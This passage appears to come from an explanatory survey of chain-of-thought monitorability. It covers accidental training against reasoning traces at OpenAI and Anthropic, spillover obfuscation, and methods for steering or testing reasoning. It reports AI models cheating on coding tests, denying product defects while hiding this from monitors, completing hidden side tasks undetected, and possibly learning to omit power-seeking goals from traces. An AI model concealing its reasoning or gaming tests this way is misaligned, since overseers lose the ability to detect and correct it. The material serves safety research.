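OpenAI concluded that the error probably had little effect on monitorability, based on two main lines of evidence. First, it compared scores from graders that received the trace with scores from graders that did not. These scores agreed about as often as scores from two graders that both lacked the trace and had slightly different prompts, so access to the trace had no easily measured effect on the reward.

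The other was that the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI took this score from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by its researchers. One measure from that paper multiplies the share of relevant cases that a monitor flags by the share of other cases that it correctly passes. A monitor that flags 80% of misbehaviour and passes 90% of good behaviour scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0. OpenAI also reran the training for a second affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found the score unaffected, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

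OpenAI also ran smaller experiments in which it deliberately put varying amounts of pressure on traces and looked for changes in properties such as how confident the reasoning sounded. The properties it examined did not change, even though all but one of the experiments put more samples under pressure than the accident had in any released model.

### What the evidence could not rule out

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI. Its reviewer estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern that news of the error would otherwise have raised about deploying these models. The reviewer still saw a chance, tentatively put at "3%?", that training had taught the models not to mention power-seeking goals or other worrying things in their traces.

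The review describes how this could have happened without showing up in OpenAI's tests. Suppose that in 0.1% of the graded rollouts, the model's trace mentions a goal of gaining power, and the grader gives those rollouts a worse score and scores the rest normally. The model gradually learns not to mention the goal, while the rest of its reasoning and its monitorability score stay the same.

Redwood thinks the comparison of graders would not have revealed this, because two graders that don't see the trace might easily disagree 3% of the time if their prompts differ, and that much noise would hide even a 1% effect from the trace. Redwood would have preferred a more sensitive measure: the average difference between the scores given with and without the trace, divided by the standard deviation of the reward.

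Such a small effect could still matter because the training run was so large. In the scenario, the affected rollouts are 0.1% of 1.5% of the total, or 1.5 in 100,000. The review gives a figure ten times as high, which would be right for 1% of 1.5%. If the run contained ten trillion tokens, as the reviewer guesses, 150 million of them would be affected. Using the higher figure, the reviewer thought it plausible that the affected share involved more reinforcement learning than almost any published study of how training damages monitorability. The corrected figure weakens that comparison, but only OpenAI knows by how much, because it keeps the size of its training runs secret.

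The calculation also assumes that weak pressure over many rollouts does the same damage as strong pressure over proportionally fewer. Redwood expects this from the mathematics of simple training algorithms but knows of no strong evidence for or against it in practice. OpenAI's smaller experiments show that some properties of a trace are hard to change by accident, but they don't settle the question, because a model might learn to drop a rare remark about its goals much faster than it learns to sound confident.

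Even in this scenario, Redwood expects the trace would usually still reveal a plan to do something damaging. But the developer would lose an early sign that the model has bad goals, which might have prompted a closer look at the model and at later models trained on its outputs. This makes the scenario less dangerous than a general loss of monitorability, but harder to test for, since nobody knows how often the model would have mentioned bad goals without the error.

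Redwood's verdict depends partly on trusting OpenAI. OpenAI added information to its post to answer the reviewer's most important questions, but in several places it still asserted that something was fine without giving the evidence. According to the review, a reader who assumed that OpenAI had picked its evidence to reassure people would find the post "absolutely not convincing".

### Anthropic's repeated errors

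A month earlier, Anthropic had reported a larger exposure in a risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. A technical error had let the code that calculates rewards read the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. That code sometimes included preference models, which score a response by how much people would like it. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Redwood's review of OpenAI's post gives the 8% figure for all three models.

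Anthropic said it did not know whether the error had significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thought it might have made the model somewhat better at keeping secrets. In the SHADE-Arena test, a model must complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. Among attempts with long reasoning traces, the share that succeeded undetected rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview is also more capable than those models, which could explain the increase instead. Two of the earlier models had been trained with the same error, which makes the error a less likely explanation.

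Another test was more reassuring. Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model solved them just as well. If the original wording had contained useful hidden information, the paraphrase should have destroyed some of it. The test covered only mathematics, where there is little incentive to hide anything.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two earlier cases. A separate error exposed traces in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training samples, mostly near the end of training. With Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, Anthropic seems not to have clearly decided whether to avoid grading the reasoning.

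Redwood argues that the large error would have been easy to find. It exposed reasoning in 8% of the inputs to the reward code, so someone who checked 100 random inputs for reasoning would have had a $0.92^{100}$ chance of missing it, or about 0.02%. The same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding the smaller error. To catch that one, Redwood suggests an automatic test that changes only the trace in a sample of rollouts and checks whether the reward changes.

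The essay also praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its own models' reasoning out of the reward, but OpenAI soon disclosed that it had made the same mistake. That it happened at both companies suggests that a policy against grading reasoning is not enough without software to enforce it.

Anthropic's safety case did not depend much on reading traces. In its report, Anthropic wrote that monitoring reasoning is not a reliable way to detect harmful intentions in general. It claimed only that if something doesn't appear in a trace, the model probably hasn't done complicated step-by-step reasoning about it. Redwood accepted this and mainly objected that a company that can repeatedly miss one training error may miss a worse one.

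### Pressure on the output can reach the reasoning

Both of Redwood's essays suggest that the accidents may matter less than ordinary training on outputs. Such training can change a model's reasoning even if no grader receives that reasoning. Researchers call this effect spillover.

Korbak and colleagues give one reason for this. The same network writes the trace and the output, so training it to make its output look good may teach it to make its traces look good too. Another reason is how reinforcement learning assigns credit. GRPO gives every token in a rollout, including those in the trace, the same advantage. Suppose a model sometimes writes "I'll tell the customer it's fixed" in its trace, and a grader that reads only the output penalises the false assurance that follows. Each penalty also makes the sentence in the trace less likely. This does no harm if the model stops deceiving customers.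 But if it sometimes deceives them without writing the plan first, and the grader misses some of those cases, training may reduce the written plans faster than the deception.

*Output supervision can obfuscate the CoT* demonstrates spillover in experiments where training against a monitor that received only outputs made traces harder to monitor. Two countermeasures improved monitorability in two of three settings while the models did the task about as well or better. Hadida and colleagues found in 2026 that the resulting obfuscation can carry over to tasks not used in training.

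Anthropic describes two less direct ways that training could shape its own models' reasoning. Early in training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Some of the oldest models had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Mythos Preview also occasionally writes text that resembles reasoning in its replies to users. Rewards on those replies could teach it to reason in a more user-friendly way, which may then appear in its traces.

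Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research currently guesses that Anthropic's models write out much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, and that spillover explains more of the difference than the accidental grading does. If he is right, a developer could obey the rule against grading reasoning and still produce uninformative traces. For this reason, the review of OpenAI's error warns activists and company staff not to focus too much on the rule.

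### Outcome training can also help

Rewards for correct answers do not always make traces less informative. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small models with rewards only for correct answers and the right format. They tested monitorability mainly by adding hints to questions and checking how well a second model could identify the hints' influence from the trace. They calculated the score as the same product used in *Monitoring Monitorability*.

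Most of the improvement came in the first 300 training steps, when the average score rose 0.06 to 0.17 above its starting value, depending on the training data. Over the next 500 steps, the further change ranged from a loss of 0.04 to a gain of 0.09. These figures compare the highest score in each period, so they probably overstate the gains somewhat.

The kind of training data strongly affected how easy the models were to monitor. Science questions helped least, and made one of the models less monitorable on several tests. Tasks that require following precise instructions helped most in the early phase. When Xiong and colleagues added a stage of these tasks after training on mathematics, code and science, the best score rose from 0.54 to 0.64 in one model and from 0.42 to 0.57 in the other. Getting better at the tasks did not reliably make a model easier to monitor, and in some domains performance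 and monitorability moved in opposite directions.

Yu and colleagues, by contrast, had found that outcome training often makes the answer depend less on the trace. The two results are compatible because Xiong and colleagues did not find that answers relied more on the reasoning. They attribute their gains mainly to responses becoming more uniform and drawing more on the question, including any hint in it. Traces may therefore mention a hint more often, which helps a monitor, without having more influence on the answer.

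Despite the early gains, the most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra scores lower than earlier models on the company's standard monitorability tests. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects the decline to continue as models improve, partly because they can do more without a reasoning trace and partly because training can increase their control over what they write in one. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a similar trend in the institute's tests of unreleased models. If traces are becoming less informative even when developers try not to grade them, there is more reason to look for a kind of grading that helps.

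### Rewarding reasoning for being informative

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a trace for how much it reveals about the model's output. The reward doesn't depend on whether the trace is correct or shows good intentions. Training uses no monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade. Earlier attempts to reward models directly when a monitor judged them accurately produced only limited and inconsistent gains.

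They want to increase the mutual information between trace and output, which measures how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the prompt. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, shows that mutual information above zero is necessary but not sufficient for successful monitoring.

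To estimate it, the model samples $n$ traces $z_1, \dots, z_n$ with outputs $o_1, \dots, o_n$ for the same prompt. Let $p_{ik}$ be the probability that the model gives output $o_i$ after trace $z_k$, and let $|o_i|$ be the length of that output in tokens. The reward for the $i$th trace is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\log\frac{p_{ii}}{\bar{p}_i}, \qquad \bar{p}_i = \frac{p_{i1} + \dots + p_{in}}{n}.$$

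The reward is positive when a trace makes its own output more likely than the group's traces do on average. Suppose there are four traces and the output is a single token. If the token has probability 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of the others, the average is 0.3 and the reward is $\log(0.9/0.3)$, or about 1.1. If every trace is a vague "Let me think about this" and the output is equally likely after all four, the reward is 0.

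A model could earn this reward by inventing a private code in which, say, "Let me check the file" means that it is about to cheat. The method therefore limits how much the model's outputs after a given trace can differ from the original model's. A phrase that used to precede honest work must still mostly precede it, which makes a new code harder to develop, though not impossible. The method also gives no extra credit to traces in the most informative quarter of each group, so that training concentrates on the less informative ones.

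#### Three damaged models

The team tested the method on three models whose traces had become less informative in different ways. The first, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, had learned to keep its reasoning short. Another model rated its monitorability on a scale from 0 to 4, and on a set of hard science questions the shorter reasoning had lowered the score from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56% of that loss while preserving 80% of the reduction in length. On two other sets of questions, it recovered 42% and 24%. The abstract's claim that the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability in all three models is too strong for this one. A simple reward for longer traces did about as well here.

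The second was a small Qwen model that had learned to cheat on programming tests without a monitor noticing. The third was a customer-support version of GPT-OSS-120B that denied product defects. It had learned to hide this in its reasoning only from training documents that described a monitor and a threat of shutdown. The table gives the results for these two models, including results for training without the limit on output changes and for training with a reward based only on trace length.

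| Measure, % | Damaged model | Full method | Without the limit | Length reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: cheats on the tests | 86.3 | 26.6 | 10.7 | 64.4 |
| Coding: solves the problem properly | 11.2 | 48.6 | 20.7 | 26.5 |
| Coding: monitor flags cheating | 1.4 | 37.4 | 54.5 | 3.9 |
| Coding: monitor flags honest attempts | 2.9 | 3.9 | 20.1 | 3.0 |
| Support: denies a defect | 55.6 | 24.5 | 0 | 15.8 |
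| Support: monitor flags denials | 39.5 | 93.1 | no denials | 38.8 |

Longer traces do not explain these gains, since the length reward left cheating almost as hard to detect as before. The support model trained with that reward also refused to answer two-thirds of the time. The limit on changes in output made the coding model much better at solving problems and greatly reduced false alarms, but the support model did better without it on every measure in the table.

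The coding monitor still misses more than 60% of the remaining cheating, but undetected cheating falls from about 85% of all attempts to about 17%, mainly because the model cheats less. The support model's denials also became less common and much easier to detect, although it had denied a defect less than 1% of the time before any of this training.

The reward did not favour honesty, yet it made both models more honest. Anwar and colleagues distinguish two ways for a trace to become more informative. In revelation, the model behaves as before but its trace shows what it is doing. In replacement, the model moves to a different combination of reasoning and behaviour. The coding model could already write correct programs if it began with suitable reasoning, and training made it produce that reasoning more often. Because the reward does not favour good behaviour as such, replacement could in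 principle make a model behave worse if its bad behaviour came with the more informative traces.

#### Models with undamaged reasoning

The method also helped a 7-billion-parameter model that nobody had deliberately damaged. On three sets of harmful requests, a monitor read part of the trace and predicted whether the response would be safe. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe responses, rose from 63.8% to 74.6% on one set and by about five percentage points on each of the others. The traces became slightly shorter. Unsafe responses became less common on two sets and about one percentage point more common on the third.

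The evidence that the reasoning also had more influence on the answer is weaker. The team measured the share of traces in which at least one passage clearly changed the probability of the final answer. In undamaged models, this share rose in every comparison, for example from 24% to 32% on ethical questions with a misleading cue. But the margins of error overlapped, and the traces had roughly doubled in length.

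Anwar and colleagues checked whether the models were just copying their answers into their traces, and found that removing the copies hardly changed the results. They have not yet shown that the gains survive further training or deliberate evasion by a model. Estimating the reward for agents that take many steps would also require a lot of computation.

The method also does little to address Redwood's main worry about OpenAI's error. A trace such as "I'll replace the login function with this version" can predict the output very well without giving the reason for the change. If a model has a goal that doesn't affect its output on a given task, mentioning the goal doesn't help predict that output, so the reward gives the model no incentive to mention it.

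## Inserting instructions into the reasoning while the model works

Rewards and penalties change what a model tends to write in future traces. A developer can also write part of the current trace without changing the model. An added sentence influences the rest of the trace just as the model's own sentences do, so a developer can use it to steer the model while it works, as well as to test what causes an answer or to produce training data.

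### How Thinking Intervention works

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention*, describe a program that watches the trace as it grows. When the latest text ends in one of a set of trigger strings, the program appends a prepared sentence $v$, and the model continues from there. If $x$ is the request, $r_k$ the trace so far and $M$ the model,

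$$r_{k+1} = \begin{cases} r_k \oplus v & \text{if } r_k \text{ ends in a trigger},\\ r_k \oplus M(x \oplus r_k) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The trigger may be the marker that opens the trace, the marker that closes it, or a word such as "wait" that often comes before a change of direction. A more general version can also replace text the model has already written.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a travel itinerary with no commas. A model may lose track of this constraint while it plans the trip. The usual remedy is to add a reminder to the prompt: "Ensure the answer does not use any commas." Thinking Intervention instead inserts "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas" directly after the marker that opens the reasoning trace. The model continues from this sentence, which reads like its own reasoning, then plans the trip and writes the answer. Software can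 check the answer for commas.

### Gains over ordinary prompting

The comma request resembles those in IFEval, a set of about 500 prompts with instructions that software can check. Wu and colleagues tested QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, and several smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which each model followed every instruction.

| Model | Request only | Sentence in trace | Reminder in prompt | Both |
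|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 55.1 | 61.0 | 61.0 | 62.9 |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 70.4 | 75.4 | 72.8 | 74.3 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 70.4 | 77.1 | 75.2 | 77.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 79.3 | 82.3 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 56.6 | 65.4 | 62.9 | 66.2 |
| R1-Llama-70B | 79.9 | 80.4 | 82.1 | 82.4 |

The paper's headline gain of 6.7 points for R1-Qwen-32B compares the inserted sentence with the bare request. But the inserted sentence also repeats the constraint, and repeating it in the prompt gained 4.8 points. It is fairer to compare the two middle columns, where the inserted sentence scored one to three points higher in four models, the same in one and lower in the largest.

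Position mattered more when instructions conflicted. Each item in the SEP dataset contains a main task, some data to work on and, within the data, an unrelated instruction that the model should ignore. The inserted sentence told the model to follow the instructions in the task block and none in the data block. R1-Qwen-32B ignored the stray instruction 34.8% of the time with the ordinary prompt, 46.2% with a reminder in the prompt, 50.2% with the sentence in the trace and 66.4% with both. For QwQ-32B, the prompt reminder raised the rate from 22.2% to 36.2%, more than the inserted sentence, which raised it to 31.4%. Adding the sentence changed the models' performance on the main task by less than one point.

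The team tested safe refusal on XSTest, which has 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The R1 models answered nearly all the harmless questions but refused fewer than 20% of the harmful ones. Opening the trace with "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant" raised refusals of harmful requests by about 40 percentage points. It also reduced the share of harmless questions answered, by less than two points for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models and by more for the 7-billion-parameter model. When the team combined the sentence with a prompt that ranks safety above other goals, R1-Qwen-32B refused about 75% of harmful requests and answered about 95% of harmless ones.

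These tests measured only the answer. In another test, the team inserted a sentence telling the model not to think too much and measured the length of the trace. On 500 MATH problems, R1-Qwen-32B's average trace shrank from 3,101 tokens to 2,388, while accuracy fell from 90.8% to 90.0%. The inserted sentence shortened QwQ-32B's trace by only 4%, while a similar request in the prompt shortened it by 12%.

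### The attention evidence

Wu and colleagues explain their results in terms of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. They plotted attention while a model reasoned about requests from a safety benchmark. The model attended mostly to the reasoning trace and little to the prompt, and much more to an inserted sentence than to a reminder in the prompt.

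This explanation is plausible, but the team did not change the attention to see whether the benefit disappeared. It also predicts that reminders in the prompt should do little, yet on IFEval they achieved about half or more of the inserted sentence's gain in every model, and in R1-Llama-70B they outperformed the inserted sentence.

### A comparison with sentences of the same length

Any unfamiliar opening might change how the model reasons, so comparing an inserted sentence with no sentence, or with a reminder in the prompt, does not show whether the sentence's meaning matters. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with control sentences in *Entertain, then Cancel*.

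The team studied everyday inferences. A person who hears "some students passed" usually concludes that not all did, although the sentence would also be true if everyone had passed. Reasoning made 30 of 40 open models less likely to give the everyday reading of "some" or "or". In a preliminary experiment, the team began the model's reasoning trace with one of three sentences, each 26 tokens long. One was about what the speaker intends to convey, one was an instruction to reason carefully step by step, and one was an instruction to check what the words strictly entail. The table gives the percentage of everyday readings for two Qwen3 models, and the models' accuracy on indirect answers, such as "I wore gloves" in reply to "Did you leave fingerprints?"

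| Condition | 8B: some | 8B: or | 8B: indirect answers | 32B: some | 32B: or | 32B: indirect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 29.5 | 37.4 | 76.5 | 65.4 | 55.6 | 83.9 |
| Ordinary reasoning | 0.0 | 1.0 | 83.5 | 15.4 | 8.1 | 83.5 |
| Neutral sentence | 2.6 | 1.0 | 77.5 | 10.3 | 6.1 | 84.9 |
| Logic sentence | 9.0 | 4.0 | 78.9 | 9.0 | 8.1 | 80.4 |
| Intent sentence | 12.8 | 15.2 | 78.2 | 29.5 | 26.3 | 84.6 |

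The intent sentence restored more everyday readings than either control in both models, so its meaning seems to matter. The evidence is weak for "some" in the smaller model, where the percentages fit 26 test items answered three times each. If so, the intent sentence produced only three more everyday readings than the logic sentence. The gaps are wider for "or" and in the larger model.

In the smaller model, all three sentences also had a side effect, reducing accuracy on indirect answers by about five points. Without the controls, this drop would have looked like an effect of the attention to intent.

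Kou and colleagues decided in advance that the intent sentence should recover at least half of the everyday readings lost to reasoning, with at most a one-point loss on indirect answers. For "some", it recovered 43% in the smaller model and 28% in the larger one. It did much better in the newer Qwen3.5-9B, raising everyday readings from 1.3% to 44.9%, compared with 39.7% without reasoning. But none of the four planned remedies the team tested, including a sentence at the start of the trace, met the criteria it had set for them.

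Ending the trace early worked better on these questions. When the team cut Qwen3-8B's trace after 128 tokens and asked for an answer, the model used the everyday reading of "some" more often than it did with no reasoning. After the full trace, it almost never used that reading. Taking the early answer raised accuracy on one set of "some" and "or" questions from 1.2% to 20.5%, while an instruction in the prompt raised it to only 3.5%. But the prompt instruction improved the overall score more because it also helped with other kinds of question.

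### Adjusting attention heads

A program can also change the network's activations, or hidden states, which are the numbers the model uses to compute its next token. The existing text stays the same, but everything the model writes afterwards may change.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time*, used this to make reasoning more or less direct. They worked on attention heads, the units in each layer that gather information from earlier tokens. They split traces into steps at blank lines and labelled a step non-linear if it contained a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", which often signals that the model is checking its work or trying another approach. Then they trained a simple classifier on each head's output, and for some heads it could tell linear from non-linear steps more than 85% of the time.

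Their method, CREST, averages a head's output over the non-linear steps to find a direction $v$, which is scaled to length 1. After each step of a new trace, it removes the part of the head's output $x$ that lies along $v$, then restores the original length:

$$x' = x - (x \cdot v)\,v, \qquad \hat{x} = \frac{\lVert x\rVert}{\lVert x'\rVert}\,x'.$$

For instance, if $x = (3, 4)$ and $v = (1, 0)$, removing the first component leaves $(0, 4)$, and rescaling gives $(0, 5)$.

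An earlier version of the method could strengthen the direction as well as weaken it. On one problem, the model took 17 steps unedited, 12 with non-linear reasoning weakened and 45 with it strengthened, and it reached the same correct answer each time. Adjusting the heads with the least accurate classifiers hardly changed the number of steps, which suggests that the effect is specific to the chosen heads.

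CREST's most consistent effect was to shorten the reasoning. In a 7-billion-parameter R1 model, the average trace on MATH500 fell from 4,020 tokens to 2,661, while accuracy rose from 91.6% to 92.4%. On AIME competition problems, traces became about a third shorter and accuracy did not change. The largest reported gain in accuracy, 17.5 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AMC23, would be seven problems in a set of 40. For the same model on the 2025 AIME, the paper reports a gain of 10 points in one table and 3.3 in another.

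The labels depend on particular words, so CREST may partly be discouraging those words. A simpler method that only makes the model less likely to write "Wait" or "Alternatively" cut the 7-billion-parameter model's MATH500 traces by 21%, compared with CREST's 34%, and gave the same accuracy. The team did not measure whether the remaining steps were any sounder.

### REACT: one early edit for safety

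Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *REACT*, edited a hidden state only once, near the start of the trace. They collected 170 pairs of responses, each pair containing a safe and an unsafe response to the same request. They took the average difference between the hidden states of the safe and unsafe responses as a starting direction, then adjusted it so that adding it made safe continuations more likely and unsafe ones less likely.

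For each new request, the model writes the first few tokens of its trace normally. A separate classifier, the gate, uses the hidden state to predict whether the request is harmful. If so, the program adds the direction at the third token and makes no further edits. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter R1 model. A response to a harmful request counts as safe only if a second model classifies both the trace and the answer as safe.

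| Measure | No edit | Edit on every request | Edit with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses on StrongREJECT, % | 29.1 | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| Safe responses on a SORRY-Bench set, % | 47.5 | 75.1 | 75.0 |
| Refusals of ordinary requests, % | 5.3 | 10.7 | 5.4 |
| Usefulness on ordinary requests, out of 100 | 92.0 | 87.4 | 91.9 |

The edit therefore changed both the reasoning and the answer, mostly by making the model refuse explicitly and offer a lawful alternative. Without the gate, it also doubled refusals of ordinary requests.

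The team then examined why such a small change had so large an effect. The model's traces usually began "Okay, so I'm", and the team edited the hidden state at "so". In 94% of comparable StrongREJECT cases, this changed the next word from "I" to "the". Substituting only that word, without editing the hidden state, raised safe responses by 49.6 points, compared with 50.7 for the full edit. When the team edited the hidden state but forced the model to write its original next word, the benefit disappeared. About 98% of the effect therefore came through one visible word, making the activation edit nearly equivalent to a one-word text edit.

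### Choosing where to intervene and what to write

Early edits worked best in both kinds of experiment. Wu and colleagues found that their safety sentence had less effect in the middle or near the end of the trace, and suggest that a model becomes harder to redirect once it has reasoned for a while along one line. The REACT team applied the same direction at the same strength to different tokens. Safe responses rose by 27 to 55 points when the edit came at the second to sixth tokens, but only by 8 to 12 points at the seventh to ninth. The best position also depended on the surrounding words, and after a neutral opening such as "First,", it moved to the fourth token the model wrote after that opening.

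Edits work best early in the trace, but the evidence that a response will be unsafe improves as the trace goes on. The REACT team trained classifiers to predict from hidden states whether a response would be unsafe. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored 0.65 from the prompt alone and 0.75 by the fifth token of the trace. By then, the same edit had only about half of its greatest effect.

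SafeThink instead checks the trace repeatedly with a safety model and revises the text when necessary. Its rate of safe responses was 6 to 8 points higher than REACT's, at similar usefulness, but it needed thousands of calls to the safety model. REACT used one simple classifier and at most one edit per request.

A longer, more detailed safety sentence made R1-Qwen-32B refuse more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. Changing "I" to "you" in the sentence made little difference. Wu and colleagues also had a second model rewrite the trace during generation, which sometimes worked better than a fixed sentence but added computation.

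These methods may help models with weak safeguards more. Qwen3-8B, which already gave safe responses about 80% of the time, gained only 5.9 points on StrongREJECT from an edit at the first token and lost 4.8 points from an edit at the fifth. Evidence on side effects is limited. REACT tested the gate on short general requests, which did not cover mathematics, programming or harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The gate may misjudge such questions even if it rarely interferes with ordinary requests.

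### Who can write into a trace

All these edits used models whose weights anyone can download. A person who runs such a model controls the software that assembles its text, so they can choose how the trace begins. Editing activations also requires access to the calculations inside the network.

In 2025 Wu and colleagues reported that most providers of closed models did not let users intervene in the reasoning. They warned that public access could help malicious users get around safety measures, since a model may continue from a harmful sentence as readily as from a helpful one. They advised providers to weigh that risk before offering the feature. A provider can still use the technique internally, for example to insert its own standing instructions into the reasoning.

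Qwen's developers use a similar method to limit how long Qwen3 reasons. When the model reaches its limit, the software adds a first-person sentence beginning "Considering the limited time by the user" and closes the trace. Kou and colleagues checked whether this sentence affected their results, and found much the same shift towards literal readings when they closed the trace without it.

With closed models, Kou and colleagues varied only the amount of reasoning. They could set GPT-5's effort from minimal to high, and turn Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning off or give it a token budget. They could limit Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning to as few as 128 tokens but could not turn it off. Such settings can change a model's answer even though they do not specify what it should consider. At high effort, GPT-5 took "some" to mean "not all" about 21 percentage points less often than at minimal effort.

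## Changing a reasoning step to see whether the answer changes

If a written step helps to produce the answer, changing the step should sometimes change the answer. Researchers test faithfulness this way, using edits much like those Thinking Intervention makes to steer a model. For example, in a correct trace for the pens problem, a researcher might change "3 × 12 = 36" to "3 × 12 = 34" and let the model continue. If the model then writes "34 − 6 = 28", the edited step clearly affected the next one.

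If the model still answers 30, it may never have used the line, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. The answer doesn't show which happened, so researchers also have to look at what the model writes after the edit.

### Cut traces and planted mistakes

The Anthropic paper *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced two tests of this kind. The tests used a 175-billion-parameter chat model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's traces averaged four sentences.

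In the truncation test, the team cut the trace after each sentence and asked the model to answer immediately. In the other test, a second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. In one question, 30% of a fictional people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The original model first multiplied the two percentages and got 7.2%, the correct answer. When the second model changed 24% to 20%, the original model calculated 6%, which was not among the answer options, and chose 4.67%.

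The results depended heavily on the task. The trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems. On the easiest science set, the model scored 96% with or without a trace, so the trace was largely unnecessary. But a trace can also influence answers without improving accuracy much. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%, yet planted mistakes changed the answer more often than on any other task except AQuA.

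Lanham and colleagues took an unchanged answer as a sign that the model had settled on its conclusion before it finished reasoning. That inference was fair for a model that rarely corrected itself, but it is weaker for reasoning models, which are much better at finding mistakes. On one test of locating the first error in a multi-step calculation, GPT-4 scored 44% and the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 90%.

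### Seven changes to the traces of nine models

Those scores come from a much larger version of the planted-mistake test, which von Recum, Girrbach and Akata published in February 2026 as *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They took 600 competition mathematics problems that nine open reasoning models had all solved. They cut each model's trace at five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and tried seven changes at each point, one at a time. The model then continued from each altered text eight times, which produced 168,000 continuations per model.

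In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a three-digit number that is 12 less than nine times the original. The answer is 64, since 564 = 9 × 64 − 12. The table shows how the team altered a trace for this problem. It also gives the average change in trace length over all the mathematics problems, excluding the inserted text, as a mean and a median across the nine models.

| Change | In the example | Mean change in length, % | Middle model, % |
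|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step by another model | Writes the new number as 500 + 10a + b | +50 | +6 |
| Paraphrase of the whole trace so far | The same content in more formal wording | +28 | −37 |
| Random characters | Makes the last step unreadable | +86 | +18 |
| Wikipedia text | A passage about slavery and the US Constitution | +229 | +158 |
| Wrong step | 500 plus the number is 12 less than 9 times the number | +58 | +16 |
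| False fact | An invented rule about multiplying by 9 | +64 | +20 |
| Start of an unrelated trace | Thoughts about bias in machine learning | +96 | +35 |

The models nearly always recovered. For most models and changes, at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer on almost every problem. Larger models did better, and changes near the start of the trace did more harm than later ones. The strongest models stayed above 99% even after five wrong steps separated by some of their own reasoning. Results on science and logic problems were similar.

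The example of a wrong step is a true statement of the problem. If the model that wrote the "wrong" steps often produced true ones, models recover from real errors less reliably than the results suggest. The example of a false fact is plainly false, so it is a better test, and models recovered from false facts about as well as from the "wrong" steps.

Inserting a Wikipedia passage lengthened traces by an average of 229%, as models wrote extra text to recover. Two models account for much of that average. The smallest model's traces grew by 665%, and those of Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus by 625%. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus also wrote about five times as much after a correct step was inserted, so the inserted content probably explains little of its growth.

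#### Expressions of doubt

Models often responded to an edit with a phrase such as "Wait, no, that's not quite right". A classifier counted expressions of doubt in the 20 sentences after each edit. In unedited traces, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt. The share rose after most edits, especially irrelevant or misleading ones, and returned to normal within about five sentences. These models clearly took the edited text into account, even though their answers did not change.

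Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. It removed much of the hedging, leaving doubt in 6.8% of the rewritten sentences, and the model continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in 7.6% of the sentences that followed. Seven of the nine models also wrote traces that were 22% to 62% shorter. Although the paraphrase kept the meaning, it reduced accuracy more consistently than any other change, including false facts. Paraphrasing had made little difference in Lanham and colleagues' experiment.

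Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is central to recovery. This is plausible, but the size of the edit may matter as well as its tone, because the paraphrase rewrote everything up to the cut while the other changes affected only one step. The team tested doubt more directly by adding "Wait" after each edit on the logic problems. This raised recovery by 20.5 percentage points when an unrelated trace had interrupted the reasoning early. It raised recovery by at most 3 points after a paraphrase and by about 1 point or less after a wrong step or false fact, though recovery from those was already high. Doubt seems most useful for bringing a model back to the right problem.

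In another test, a different model took over after the edit. QwQ-32B correctly finished 97% to 99% of problems, whichever model had started the trace. A model with 1.5 billion parameters correctly finished 65% to 68%, even when QwQ-32B had written the first part. On these problems, accuracy depended far more on which model finished the trace than on which model started it.

### Edits that changed the outcome

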